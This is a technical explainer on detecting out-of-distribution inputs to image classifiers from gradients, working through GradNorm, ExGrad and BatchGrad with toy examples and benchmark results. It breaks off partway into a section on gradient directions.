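# Detecting unusual inputs and distribution shift from a trained network's gradients and saliency maps

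## What do these detectors look for, and how are they judged?

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the same methods apply to text and speech. Nobody selects the inputs a deployed model receives, so they may include a scan from an unfamiliar machine or an object on the road that was not in any training photograph. A detector should flag such inputs before anyone acts on the model's answer. One family of detectors uses gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output or error would respond to small changes in its weights, inner activations or input. These detectors are based on the assumption that the response differs for unfamiliar inputs.

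A classifier needs such a guard because it must return one of a fixed list of classes for any input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Neither class is correct, but the network had reason to learn only the features that separate cats from dogs in its training photographs. If the airplane happens to share those features, the classifier may return "cat" or "dog" with high confidence.

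### Confidence in a two-pixel network

A network small enough to work by hand shows where that confidence comes from. Suppose images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the classes are cat and dog. The first layer computes the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂, and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation known as ReLU). The two resulting numbers are the encoding, written h: the vector of activations that enters the last layer. The last layer turns the encoding into one raw score per class, called a logit. To keep the sums easy, let it pass the first number straight to cat and the second to dog. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

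pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the image (2, 1), the encoding is (3, 1), the logits are 3 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog. "Confidence" usually means the larger probability, 0.88.

The probabilities always sum to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for "neither". They also depend only on the gap between the logits. Multiplying the image by ten, to (20, 10), changes the logits to 30 and 10 and brings confidence within about two billionths of 1, even if every training image was far dimmer. More generally, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a ReLU network that meets a mild condition, scaling up almost any input drives the confidence in some class towards 1. They add that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a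 fixed range.

Results with real images are mixed. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become more unusual. That constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with balanced classes, this means roughly equal probabilities and so low confidence.

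Confidence is therefore a bad absolute measure, but it still carries some information. In the noise experiment, a random digit received higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. However, Li and colleagues found that confidence and related scores did no better than chance at separating striped textures from the photographs their networks had trained on. The scores also struggled to distinguish images of unknown classes from ordinary training-type photographs that contain several objects. Such photographs get low confidence because of doubt about which of several fitting labels is right, which is different from doubt about whether any label fits.

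### Kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. One kind of difference is semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the model never trained on, like the airplane above. The other is covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, such as a blurred dog or a dog photographed with another camera.

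Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred dog. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that flagging it works against the main aim of machine learning, which is to handle data beyond the training set. Under their "full-spectrum" test, a detector should flag semantic shift but tolerate covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes three conventions in use, which count covariate-shifted inputs as all OOD, as all ID, or as ID only when the model classifies them correctly. All the detectors in that study reacted to covariate shift, so the same alarm on the blurred dog can count as a success in one paper and an error in another.

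Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs barely do, but researchers don't always apply these labels the same way. For the small datasets in the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sorted test sets into near and far by image content. They found content too ambiguous for ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the test sets were sorted. Zhang and colleagues label one collection, OpenImage-O, as far-OOD, while *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) labels it as near-OOD.

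A detector can also test a batch of inputs instead of a single input, which lets small deviations add up. A thousand slightly dark photographs in a row suggest a camera fault, even though one would be unremarkable. However, the result applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which inputs caused it.

### Three places to take a gradient

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. For the two-pixel image (2, 1) with the label "cat", that is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. A gradient lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to a set of numbers, which are the rates at which the loss would change if each number changed slightly. For this loss, the derivative with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for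 the correct class and 0 for the others. That gives −0.12 for cat and +0.12 for dog. The backward pass then uses the chain rule to carry these two errors back through the network.

- The *parameter gradient* concerns the weights. In the last layer it is each logit's error times the encoding (3, 1), so the four weights get −0.36 and −0.12 for cat, +0.36 and +0.12 for dog. Both the error and the size of the encoding affect it.
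- The *feature gradient* concerns the activations of an inner layer. For the encoding it is (−0.12, +0.12).
- The *input gradient* concerns the pixels, and comes to (0, −0.24). Brightening the first pixel raises both logits equally and changes nothing. Brightening the second favours cat, and lowers the loss.

A saliency map, or attribution, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The input gradient is about the simplest such map.

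Inputs have no labels at deployment, so a detector that uses the loss needs a substitute target. This can be the model's predicted class or equal probabilities for all classes. GradNorm uses equal probabilities and scores an input by the size of the resulting parameter gradient.

The choice of layer also limits what a gradient can reveal. With either stand-in target, the last layer's parameter gradient depends only on the encoding, so it can't contain information that the encoding lacks. Li and colleagues tested how much the encoding contains by training a linear classifier on encodings of both ID and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on a hard near-OOD set. Gradients from earlier layers depend on activations whose information may be missing from the encoding,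 and this experiment doesn't show whether those gradients do better.

Most gradient detectors are post hoc, meaning that they work on a trained model without changing its weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the term more strictly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, requiring that the detector also judge each input independently of the others. Post hoc detectors are practical because the model keeps its accuracy, needs no retraining, and can be used without predicting what the unusual inputs will look like.

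Papers often also call such methods model-agnostic because they fit many architectures without redesign, but this doesn't mean they perform equally well on every model. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 post hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76%, then declined as newer recipes raised accuracy further. No single detector was best across all the models.

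Even model-agnostic detectors need access to the model, so in practice they are mainly useful to whoever holds it. A parameter gradient requires the weights, and a feature gradient requires the inner activations and every layer after them, so neither can be computed through an interface that returns only text or labels. An outsider who can see exact output probabilities could estimate an input gradient by changing one pixel slightly at a time and querying the model again, but this is slow. Labels alone are usually not enough, because a small change to one pixel usually leaves the label the same, so there is no slope to measure.

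### A score and a threshold

Almost every detector computes a single score S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If higher scores indicate more ordinary inputs, the detector accepts x when S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. Analytical detectors compute the score with a fixed formula, while learned detectors train a separate network or classifier to produce it. Both kinds can set the threshold using only in-distribution (ID) data, by scoring a few thousand ordinary inputs not used in training and choosing the value that 95% of them meet or exceed.

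Some detectors have further settings, which researchers may be tempted to tune on the test data. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers used the same OOD images for tuning and testing. Their benchmark supplies separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that don't occur in the test.

Most results are reported as AUROC or FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. It needs no threshold; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is usually the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ordinary when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The choice of positive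 class changes FPR95 but not AUROC, so FPR95 values are comparable across papers only when the papers use the same definition.

Neither metric takes account of how rare the unusual inputs are. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 10 of them are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the FPR95 is 50%:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990 ID inputs | about 9,490 | about 500 |
| 10 OOD inputs | about 5 | about 5 |

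Someone who checks every alarm will check about 100 alarms for each true one. Even with an FPR95 of zero, the detector would catch all 10 OOD inputs but still raise the 500 false alarms, because the threshold fixes their number. Cutting them to about 10 would require a threshold that accepts 99.9% of ID inputs, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector would miss at that threshold.

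The same detector looks excellent when tested on 5,000 inputs of each kind, with 2,500 true alarms and 250 false ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark for using an equal mix, which they consider unrealistic. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned that AUROC is poorly suited to groups of very unequal size. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, depends on the mix. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, about 1% in the table.

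### Yardstick scores and test sets

Gradient detectors need the extra computation of a backward pass, so they should outperform scores that need only the forward pass. Four of these scores are the usual baselines.

- *Maximum softmax probability* is simply the confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline.
- *Energy*, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) in its simplest form, and lower values mean more ordinary.
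- *Mahalanobis distance* runs from the encoding to the nearest class average μ, scaled by the covariance Σ of the training encodings: the smallest value of (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) over the classes.
- *Nearest neighbours* uses the distance from the encoding to the closest encodings in the training data.

Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In the two-pixel network, the image (1, 1) has logits 2 and 0, so its confidence is 0.88, the same as that of (2, 1). Their energies are different, at −2.13 and −3.13. But the overbright image (20, 10) has an energy of −30, so it looks more ordinary than the other two by energy, as it does by confidence.

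The published gains also depend on the metric. On a network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by switching from confidence to energy, but average AUROC rose by only one point. On pictures of house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48% to 36% while AUROC worsened from 91.9% to 91.0%.

Energy is still a standard component of detectors, and *TriScore* (2026) describes it as stronger than maximum softmax probability in many large-scale settings. But the baseline scores have known weaknesses. *CORE* (2026) notes that scores built from logits miss any OOD input that produces confident logits, as near-OOD images often do. It also finds that distance-based scores vary most between two common architectures, convolutional networks and transformers. The baselines sometimes perform poorly, too. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues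 measured an average FPR95 above 60% for the logit-based scores. When they trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance.

Most comparisons draw on the same few image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues pair them with these OOD sets:

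| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, Places365 contains scenes, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals. SSB-hard and NINCO contain objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For covariate shift, researchers commonly use ImageNet-C, which has artificial corruptions such as blur and noise; ImageNet-R, which has paintings and other renditions; and ImageNet-Sketch.

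OOD test sets need cleaning because they can contain objects from the training classes, and a detector that correctly accepts those images is marked wrong. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

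## Does the size of the gradient reveal an unfamiliar input?

Size is the simplest property of a gradient to measure, and two groups built detectors on it from opposite expectations. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected unfamiliar inputs to produce larger parameter gradients. During training, a larger gradient changes the weights more. A trained network has already learned the features it needs for familiar inputs, so an input that would still change the weights a lot probably contains something new. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expected unfamiliar inputs to produce smaller gradients and designed the GradNorm detector on that basis. Each group's experiments matched its expectation.

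Both results can be right, because the two groups chose different target labels.

### How the target label sets the sign

Each entry in the last layer's gradient is a logit's error times an activation. The L1 norm measures the gradient's size by summing the absolute values of these entries.

Two images in the two-pixel network from the previous section show the target's effect. The image (2, 1) has the encoding (3, 1) and gets a probability of 0.88 for cat. The image (2, 0) has the encoding (2, 2), so the logits tie and each class gets 0.5. The activations add up to 4 for both images, so only the errors differ.

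| Image | Probabilities | Gradient norm, target = predicted class | Gradient norm, target = equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | 4.0 | 0 |

A confident prediction produces a small gradient when the target is the predicted class, because it nearly matches that target already, and a large gradient when the target is equal probabilities for all classes. If unfamiliar images tend to get less confident predictions, their gradients are larger than those of familiar images with the first target and smaller with the second.

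Huang and colleagues found this reversal in a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet images had smaller gradients than OOD images when the target was the predicted class, but larger ones when the target gave every class equal probability. The gradient sizes of the two groups overlapped much more with the predicted class as the target. Switching to equal probabilities lowered FPR95 by 48 points on SUN, a collection of scene photographs.

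The formula for the last-layer norm may explain this. With the predicted class as the target, the norm is 2(1 − p) times the sum of the absolute activations, where p is the confidence. Ordinary images tend to have higher confidence, which shrinks the norm, and larger activations, which increase it, so the two effects partly cancel. With equal probabilities as the target, higher confidence and larger activations both increase the norm.

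Lee and AlRegib instead used what they call a confounding label, which in their experiments marked every class as correct at once. They reasoned that no input fits such a label, so even a familiar one requires some change to the weights. But a familiar input requires only a new link between known features and the strange label, while an unfamiliar one also requires new features. Their loss, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the error at each logit is large when that logit is low, regardless of how softmax would have divided the probability. The algebra therefore gives no firm prediction about which inputs will have larger gradients.

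In one study, researchers trained an 18-layer network on MNIST's handwritten digits and compared its gradients on the digits with those on house numbers and photographs. The gradients were clearly smaller on the digits, more so in some layers than in others, while the loss values overlapped. This is an easy case, though, because digits and colour photographs differ in almost every respect. Their detector didn't need a rule for whether larger or smaller gradients indicate an unfamiliar input, because they fed the separate gradient norm for each set of weights to a small classifier trained on familiar and unfamiliar examples. A later paper on the same idea, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023), also keeps a separate norm for each set.

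### GradNorm in closed form

GradNorm's target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that distribution and the model's probabilities p:

D = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ − log C

D is zero when the model's probabilities are all equal and grows as they concentrate on a few classes. The GradNorm score is the L1 norm of the gradient of D with respect to the last layer's weights. A higher score indicates a more ordinary input.

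The score reduces to a short formula in four steps.

1. Softmax gives log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z are the logits. Substituting this gives D = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/C) Σₖ zₖ − log C.
2. The derivative of D with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − 1/C.
3. The weight wₖᵢ multiplies the activation hᵢ on its way to zₖ, so the derivative with respect to that weight is (pₖ − 1/C) hᵢ.
4. Adding up the absolute values over all weights gives

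S = Σᵢ Σₖ |hᵢ| |pₖ − 1/C| = ‖h‖₁ × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|

Here ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm of the encoding, the sum of its absolute activations. Each entry of the gradient is one number from the encoding times one number from the output, so the double sum factors into an encoding term times an output term. Huang and colleagues derived this factorisation. Their version also divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before softmax, but they set the temperature to 1.

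With three classes, 1/C is 0.333, and the score works out as follows:

| Encoding norm | Probabilities | Output term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.133 | 45.3 |
| 25 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.133 | 28.3 |
| 25 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.333 | 8.3 |

An input with a small encoding can therefore score more than a third lower even when the model is just as confident, so GradNorm can detect some OOD inputs that confidence alone misses.

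The formula uses only the encoding and the probabilities. The forward pass produces both, so GradNorm needs no backward pass, even though it is usually classed as a gradient method.

One weakness of the GradNorm formula is that it gives an overbright image a very high score. The image (20, 10) from the previous section has an encoding norm of 40 and near-certain confidence, so it scores about 40, against 3.0 for (2, 1). Confidence and energy share this weakness. A possible strength appears when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, the output term is 1.998 if all the probability is on one class and 1.996 if it is split evenly between two, whereas confidence falls from 1 to 0.5. GradNorm therefore barely lowers the score of a photograph containing two objects that each fit a label, one of the cases where Li and colleagues found that confidence misleads.

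Some later papers misdescribe GradNorm. *GradOrth*, by Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), wrongly states that it uses gradients "with respect to the network's input". They ran the original code for their comparison, so the error seems to be only in the wording. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) credits GradNorm with detecting misclassified inputs, but Huang and colleagues tested it on OOD inputs. Accurate descriptions are in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *DAVIS* (2026).

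Implementing the wrong description would produce a different detector. The two-pixel network gives the images (2, 1) and (4, 1) the same probabilities, but their encoding norms are 4 and 8. Their GradNorm scores are 3.0 and 6.1. The input gradient of the same loss is (0, 0.76) for both images because it doesn't depend on the size of the encoding.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a 101-layer network that had trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and two scene collections, SUN and Places, restricted for all but Textures to classes that don't occur in ImageNet. These are the averages over the four sets:

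| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |

This was a large improvement over energy, but GradNorm still accepted more than half of the OOD images. It did best on SUN, with an FPR95 of 46%, and worst on Textures, with 61%. Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 on Textures, 52%, but also a lower AUROC.

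The size of the gain varies with the network and the metric. On DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, GradNorm's FPR95 was 41%, compared with 51% for energy, but its AUROC was less than one point higher. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised GradNorm's FPR95 from 56% to 66%, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that gradients separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs less well in very large models.

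With CIFAR-10 as the training data, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 28%, against 37% for the best of the other detectors. With CIFAR-100, it was 56% against 71%. But GradNorm did poorly on Places365, one of the test sets in the average. Its AUROC there was 66% with CIFAR-100 as the training data, seven points below energy's. None of these tests included the near-OOD sets that Zhang and colleagues later used.

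Huang and colleagues also changed one part of the detector at a time on ImageNet:

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm: last layer, L1 norm | 54.70% | 86.31% |
| Gradients of all layers | 69.35% | 81.14% |
| Gradients of the first block of layers | 73.52% | 76.41% |
| Last layer, L2 norm | 76.83% | 79.00% |
| Encoding term alone | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Output term alone | 73.18% | 81.66% |

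Neither term does much better than energy alone, but their product does. The two terms evidently make different mistakes.

The last layer beat every other choice of layers, including all of them together. One reason could be that a few layers with large gradients dominate the total. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that gradient norms in deep generative models, which learn to produce data, differ between layers by orders of magnitude and that the norms of randomly chosen layers don't correlate strongly. This explanation may not carry over to classifiers.

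The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, did far worse than L1. Huang and colleagues suggest that it gives too much weight to the largest entries. The L2 norm also factorises into an encoding term and an output term, so switching norms changes both. With 1,000 classes, the L2 output term falls from about 1.0 to 0.7 when the model splits its probability evenly between two classes instead of assigning it all to one, whereas the L1 term hardly changes.

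L1 isn't the best norm for every OOD set. Raising the gradient entries to the power 0.8 instead of 1 cut the FPR95 on Textures from 61% to 33%, but increased it on iNaturalist from 50% to 66%. The comparisons of layers and norms also used the same four OOD sets as the headline result. If those comparisons guided the design, the headline FPR95 of 54.70% is probably somewhat lower than it would be on new OOD sets.

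They also varied the temperature. The default of 1 gave the best average, although 2 did better on both scene collections. At 0.0625, the average FPR95 was 70.95%, almost exactly that of the encoding term alone. This fits the formula, because such a low temperature makes nearly every prediction look certain, so the output term is about the same for all inputs and no longer helps tell them apart.

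### Does the gradient add anything?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argued from the factorisation that if the score is just the size of the encoding times a measure of confidence, its success may have nothing to do with gradients. They also pointed out that GradNorm's output term is twice the total variation distance (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the model's probabilities and equal probabilities.

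To find out whether GradNorm's particular gradient mattered, they compared it with six other gradient scores. One of these, ExGrad, they proposed themselves. GradNorm averages the gradients over all possible labels and then takes the norm. ExGrad takes the norm for each label first and then averages, weighting each label by the probability that the model gives it:

ExGrad = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖₁

For the last layer, this also has a closed form. If the label is class k, the error there is 1 − pₖ in absolute value, and the errors at the other classes add up to another 1 − pₖ. The norm for that label is therefore 2(1 − pₖ)‖h‖₁, and the weighted average is

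ExGrad = 2‖h‖₁ × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The sum is large when the model is unsure, so high values indicate unusual inputs, the reverse of GradNorm. In the three-class examples above, ExGrad gives 31.0 to the unsure prediction and 9.3 to the confident one when both have norm 25. With norm 40, the confident prediction gets 14.8, closer to the unsure one's score. As with the predicted-class target, the two terms have opposite effects for a typical ordinary input, because its confident prediction lowers the score and its large encoding raises it.

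The tests used MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with each as the training data and each of the others as OOD data, for six pairings. The table gives the average AUROC over the six, for gradients from all layers and from the last layer only. "Uniform" and "model" refer to the probabilities used to weight the labels.

| Score | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the average gradient, model, squared L2 | 0.725 | 0.741 |
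| Average norm, uniform, L1 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| Average norm, uniform, squared L2 | 0.867 | 0.887 |
| GradNorm: norm of the average gradient, uniform, L1 | 0.892 | 0.906 |
| Average norm, model, squared L2, reweighted by log p / p | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Average norm, model, squared L2 | 0.921 | 0.919 |
| ExGrad: average norm, model, L1 | 0.926 | 0.925 |
| *ExGrad's output term, no gradient* | 0.933 | 0.933 |
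| *GradNorm's output term, no gradient* | 0.935 | 0.935 |

The two scores that don't use a gradient had the highest average AUROC. One was GradNorm without its encoding term, which reached 0.935, compared with 0.906 for the full GradNorm score. The other was ordinary confidence, which also has no encoding term and reached 0.932. The KL divergence isn't essential either, since several scores that don't use it did better than GradNorm.

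The score in the table's top row should be exactly zero for every input. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradients of log p cancel when they are weighted by the model's own probabilities. The row's AUROC of over 0.7 must therefore come from numerical error or from the way the code estimated the average. In the row below it, the last-layer score simplifies to 2(1 − 1/C)‖h‖₁, which doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so the 0.850 in that row reflects only the size of the encoding.

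The differences near the top of the table are small, vary by pairing, and rest on six pairings of three simple datasets. When the network had trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD images were house numbers, GradNorm scored 0.995 and its output term alone scored 0.948. When the network had trained on house numbers and the OOD images were handwritten digits, ExGrad scored 0.840 and GradNorm's output term scored 0.811. Overall, the results on these small datasets undermine the claim that gradients give a clear advantage, but they don't establish that the output alone is always enough.

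The encoding norm matters much more on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues multiplied several output scores by this norm, using the same network and OOD sets as Huang and colleagues. The table shows average AUROC, with energy and ExGrad's term flipped so that higher values indicate a more ordinary input.

| Output score | Alone | Times encoding norm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.792 | 0.821 |
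| Energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| GradNorm's output term | 0.816 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad's output term | 0.799 | 0.748 |

The 0.864 is GradNorm's score, since its closed form is exactly that product. Encoding norm times energy scored 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Unlike GradNorm, it is not defined using a gradient.

Igoe and colleagues then tried 12 ways of measuring the encoding's size with each of the four output scores. The best combination, energy times the encoding's 0.3-norm, reached 0.917. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair because they searched for the best setting on the test data. Measuring how much of that gain is real would require a new set of OOD images.

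ExGrad, the best gradient score on the small datasets, fell to 0.694 on ImageNet, the lowest of all the scores there. Behpour and colleagues also found ExGrad worse than GradNorm on a ResNet-50, with an average FPR95 of 47% against 40%. Igoe and colleagues say they don't know why ExGrad does so badly on ImageNet, but the conflict between its two terms is a plausible cause. On the small datasets, most of the signal came from the output, so a conflicting encoding term did little harm. The encoding's size is informative on ImageNet, and ExGrad uses it with the wrong sign.

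That doesn't explain the 0.748 in the table, because the output term there had already been flipped to agree with the encoding norm. On iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, the product scored 0.748, 0.787, 0.729 and 0.729, almost the same as the 0.743, 0.787, 0.728 and 0.728 that Huang and colleagues had measured for the encoding norm alone. The output term therefore seems to have been nearly constant, although its formula allows values from almost 0 to 1. The code may have averaged over the 1,000 classes instead of summing over them, which would have this effect, but this is a guess.

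### The feature-extraction hypothesis

Igoe and colleagues gave the name "feature-extraction hypothesis" to the intuition behind Lee and AlRegib's detector. Most of a deep network's layers extract features, and they already work well on familiar inputs. If learning a new input would require a large change to the weights, the hypothesis goes, the input must need features that the network lacks. (They describe Lee and AlRegib's target as a uniform distribution, which isn't quite right, since the label marks every class as correct and the loss is a different one. The hypothesis doesn't depend on this.)

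They object that fitting one input requires no new features. The gradient describes how to change the model's output on that input, ignoring the effect on other inputs. A network could fit a picture of an airplane to any label by adjusting a few weights in the last layer, without learning anything about airplanes.

They designed a score called BatchGrad to remove this shortcut. It adds one training image from each class to the loss, so that the gradient has to take account of familiar inputs as well:

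BatchGrad = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇(log pₖ(x) + Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ))‖₁

Over the same six pairings, BatchGrad's average AUROC was higher with only the last layer (0.925) than with all layers (0.787). If gradients detected missing features, using all layers should have worked better, because the earlier layers do most of the feature extraction. Igoe and colleagues concluded that the missing-feature hypothesis does not explain why gradient detectors work.

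The results for each pairing make this less convincing:

| Training data | OOD data | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.922 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.505 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.502 | 0.921 |

The whole gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version did no better than chance. The two versions each average 0.93 on the other four pairings.

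BatchGrad also has a design problem. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for a given set of training images BatchGrad adds the same vector to the gradient of every test input. If the network already fits the training images well, that vector is close to zero and BatchGrad is nearly the same as ExGrad. This seems to have happened in the last layer, where all six AUROCs are within 0.011 of ExGrad's. If the vector is large, it can outweigh the gradient of the test input, which might be what went wrong with the CIFAR-10 network. In both cases, the score doesn't measure how hard it would be to learn the new input while keeping the old ones.

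The simpler comparisons are better evidence against the hypothesis. On ImageNet, GradNorm's FPR95 was worse with all layers (69%) than with only the last layer (55%). On the small datasets, including the earlier layers made almost no difference to ExGrad and slightly lowered GradNorm's AUROC. If large gradients came mainly from missing features, including the earlier layers should have improved detection.

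These experiments test the hypothesis only crudely. The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes at the current weights, not how far the weights would have to move to fit the input. The loss may be steep but flatten out after a tiny step, or it may slope gently for a long way. Telling these cases apart requires the curvature, which none of the scores in this section use.

### What the critique leaves open

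The strongest part of the critique is the algebra, which holds for every dataset. A forward pass is enough to compute GradNorm, the last-layer version of ExGrad and the norm with the predicted-class target, so none of them contains information unique to gradients. Huang and colleagues were right that combining the encoding's size with the output works better on ImageNet than using either alone, but the experiments with energy show that this doesn't require a gradient. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but argue that everything earlier methods used could be obtained more easily by other means.

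The algebra covers only the last layer, and gradients from earlier layers may contain additional information. Huang and colleagues tested the network's four blocks of layers separately, and each did worse than the last layer, with FPR95 between 65% and 74%. But they used only one target and one norm and reduced each block to a single number, so their result doesn't rule out a better way to combine the layers.

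A norm also discards the gradient's direction. Two inputs can get the same GradNorm score because their encodings are the same size and their predictions are equally confident, even if completely different activations are large. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that GradNorm also loses information by averaging over labels, which merges the separate gradients for each class into one. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) compare an input's gradient with the directions typical of each training class. An input with a gradient of ordinary size can still stand out if the gradient points in a direction that is rare among the training data's gradients.

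## Does the direction of the gradient say more than its size?

A ResNet-50 classifier has about 25 million weights, and taking the norm of its full parameter gradient reduces all those values to one number. Several newer detectors use the gradient's direction, which is how much the input would change each weight relative to the others.

### Two gradients of the same size

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of all its training inputs lie on the line through the origin and (4, 3), with varying lengths and in either direction. Test input A has the gradient (4, 3) and test input B has (0, 5). Both gradients have an L2 norm of 5, so a detector that uses this norm can't tell the inputs apart.

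To compare their directions, split each gradient into a part along the line and a leftover part, called the residual. The line's unit vector is u = (0.8, 0.6). For B:

1. The inner product with u is 0 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.
2. The part along the line is 3u = (2.4, 1.8).
3. The residual is (0, 5) − (2.4, 1.8) = (−2.4, 3.2), which has length 4.

| Input | Length of gradient | Length along the line | Length of residual | Share kept |
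|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

The share kept is the gradient's length along the line divided by its full length, so it doesn't depend on the gradient's size. A gradient of (0.04, 0.03) also gets 1.0. A score based only on direction therefore loses the size information that a norm keeps, and it won't necessarily do better.

### Why familiar gradients may share a few directions

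The test works only if the training gradients leave most directions unused. One reason to expect this comes from the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of two inputs' gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

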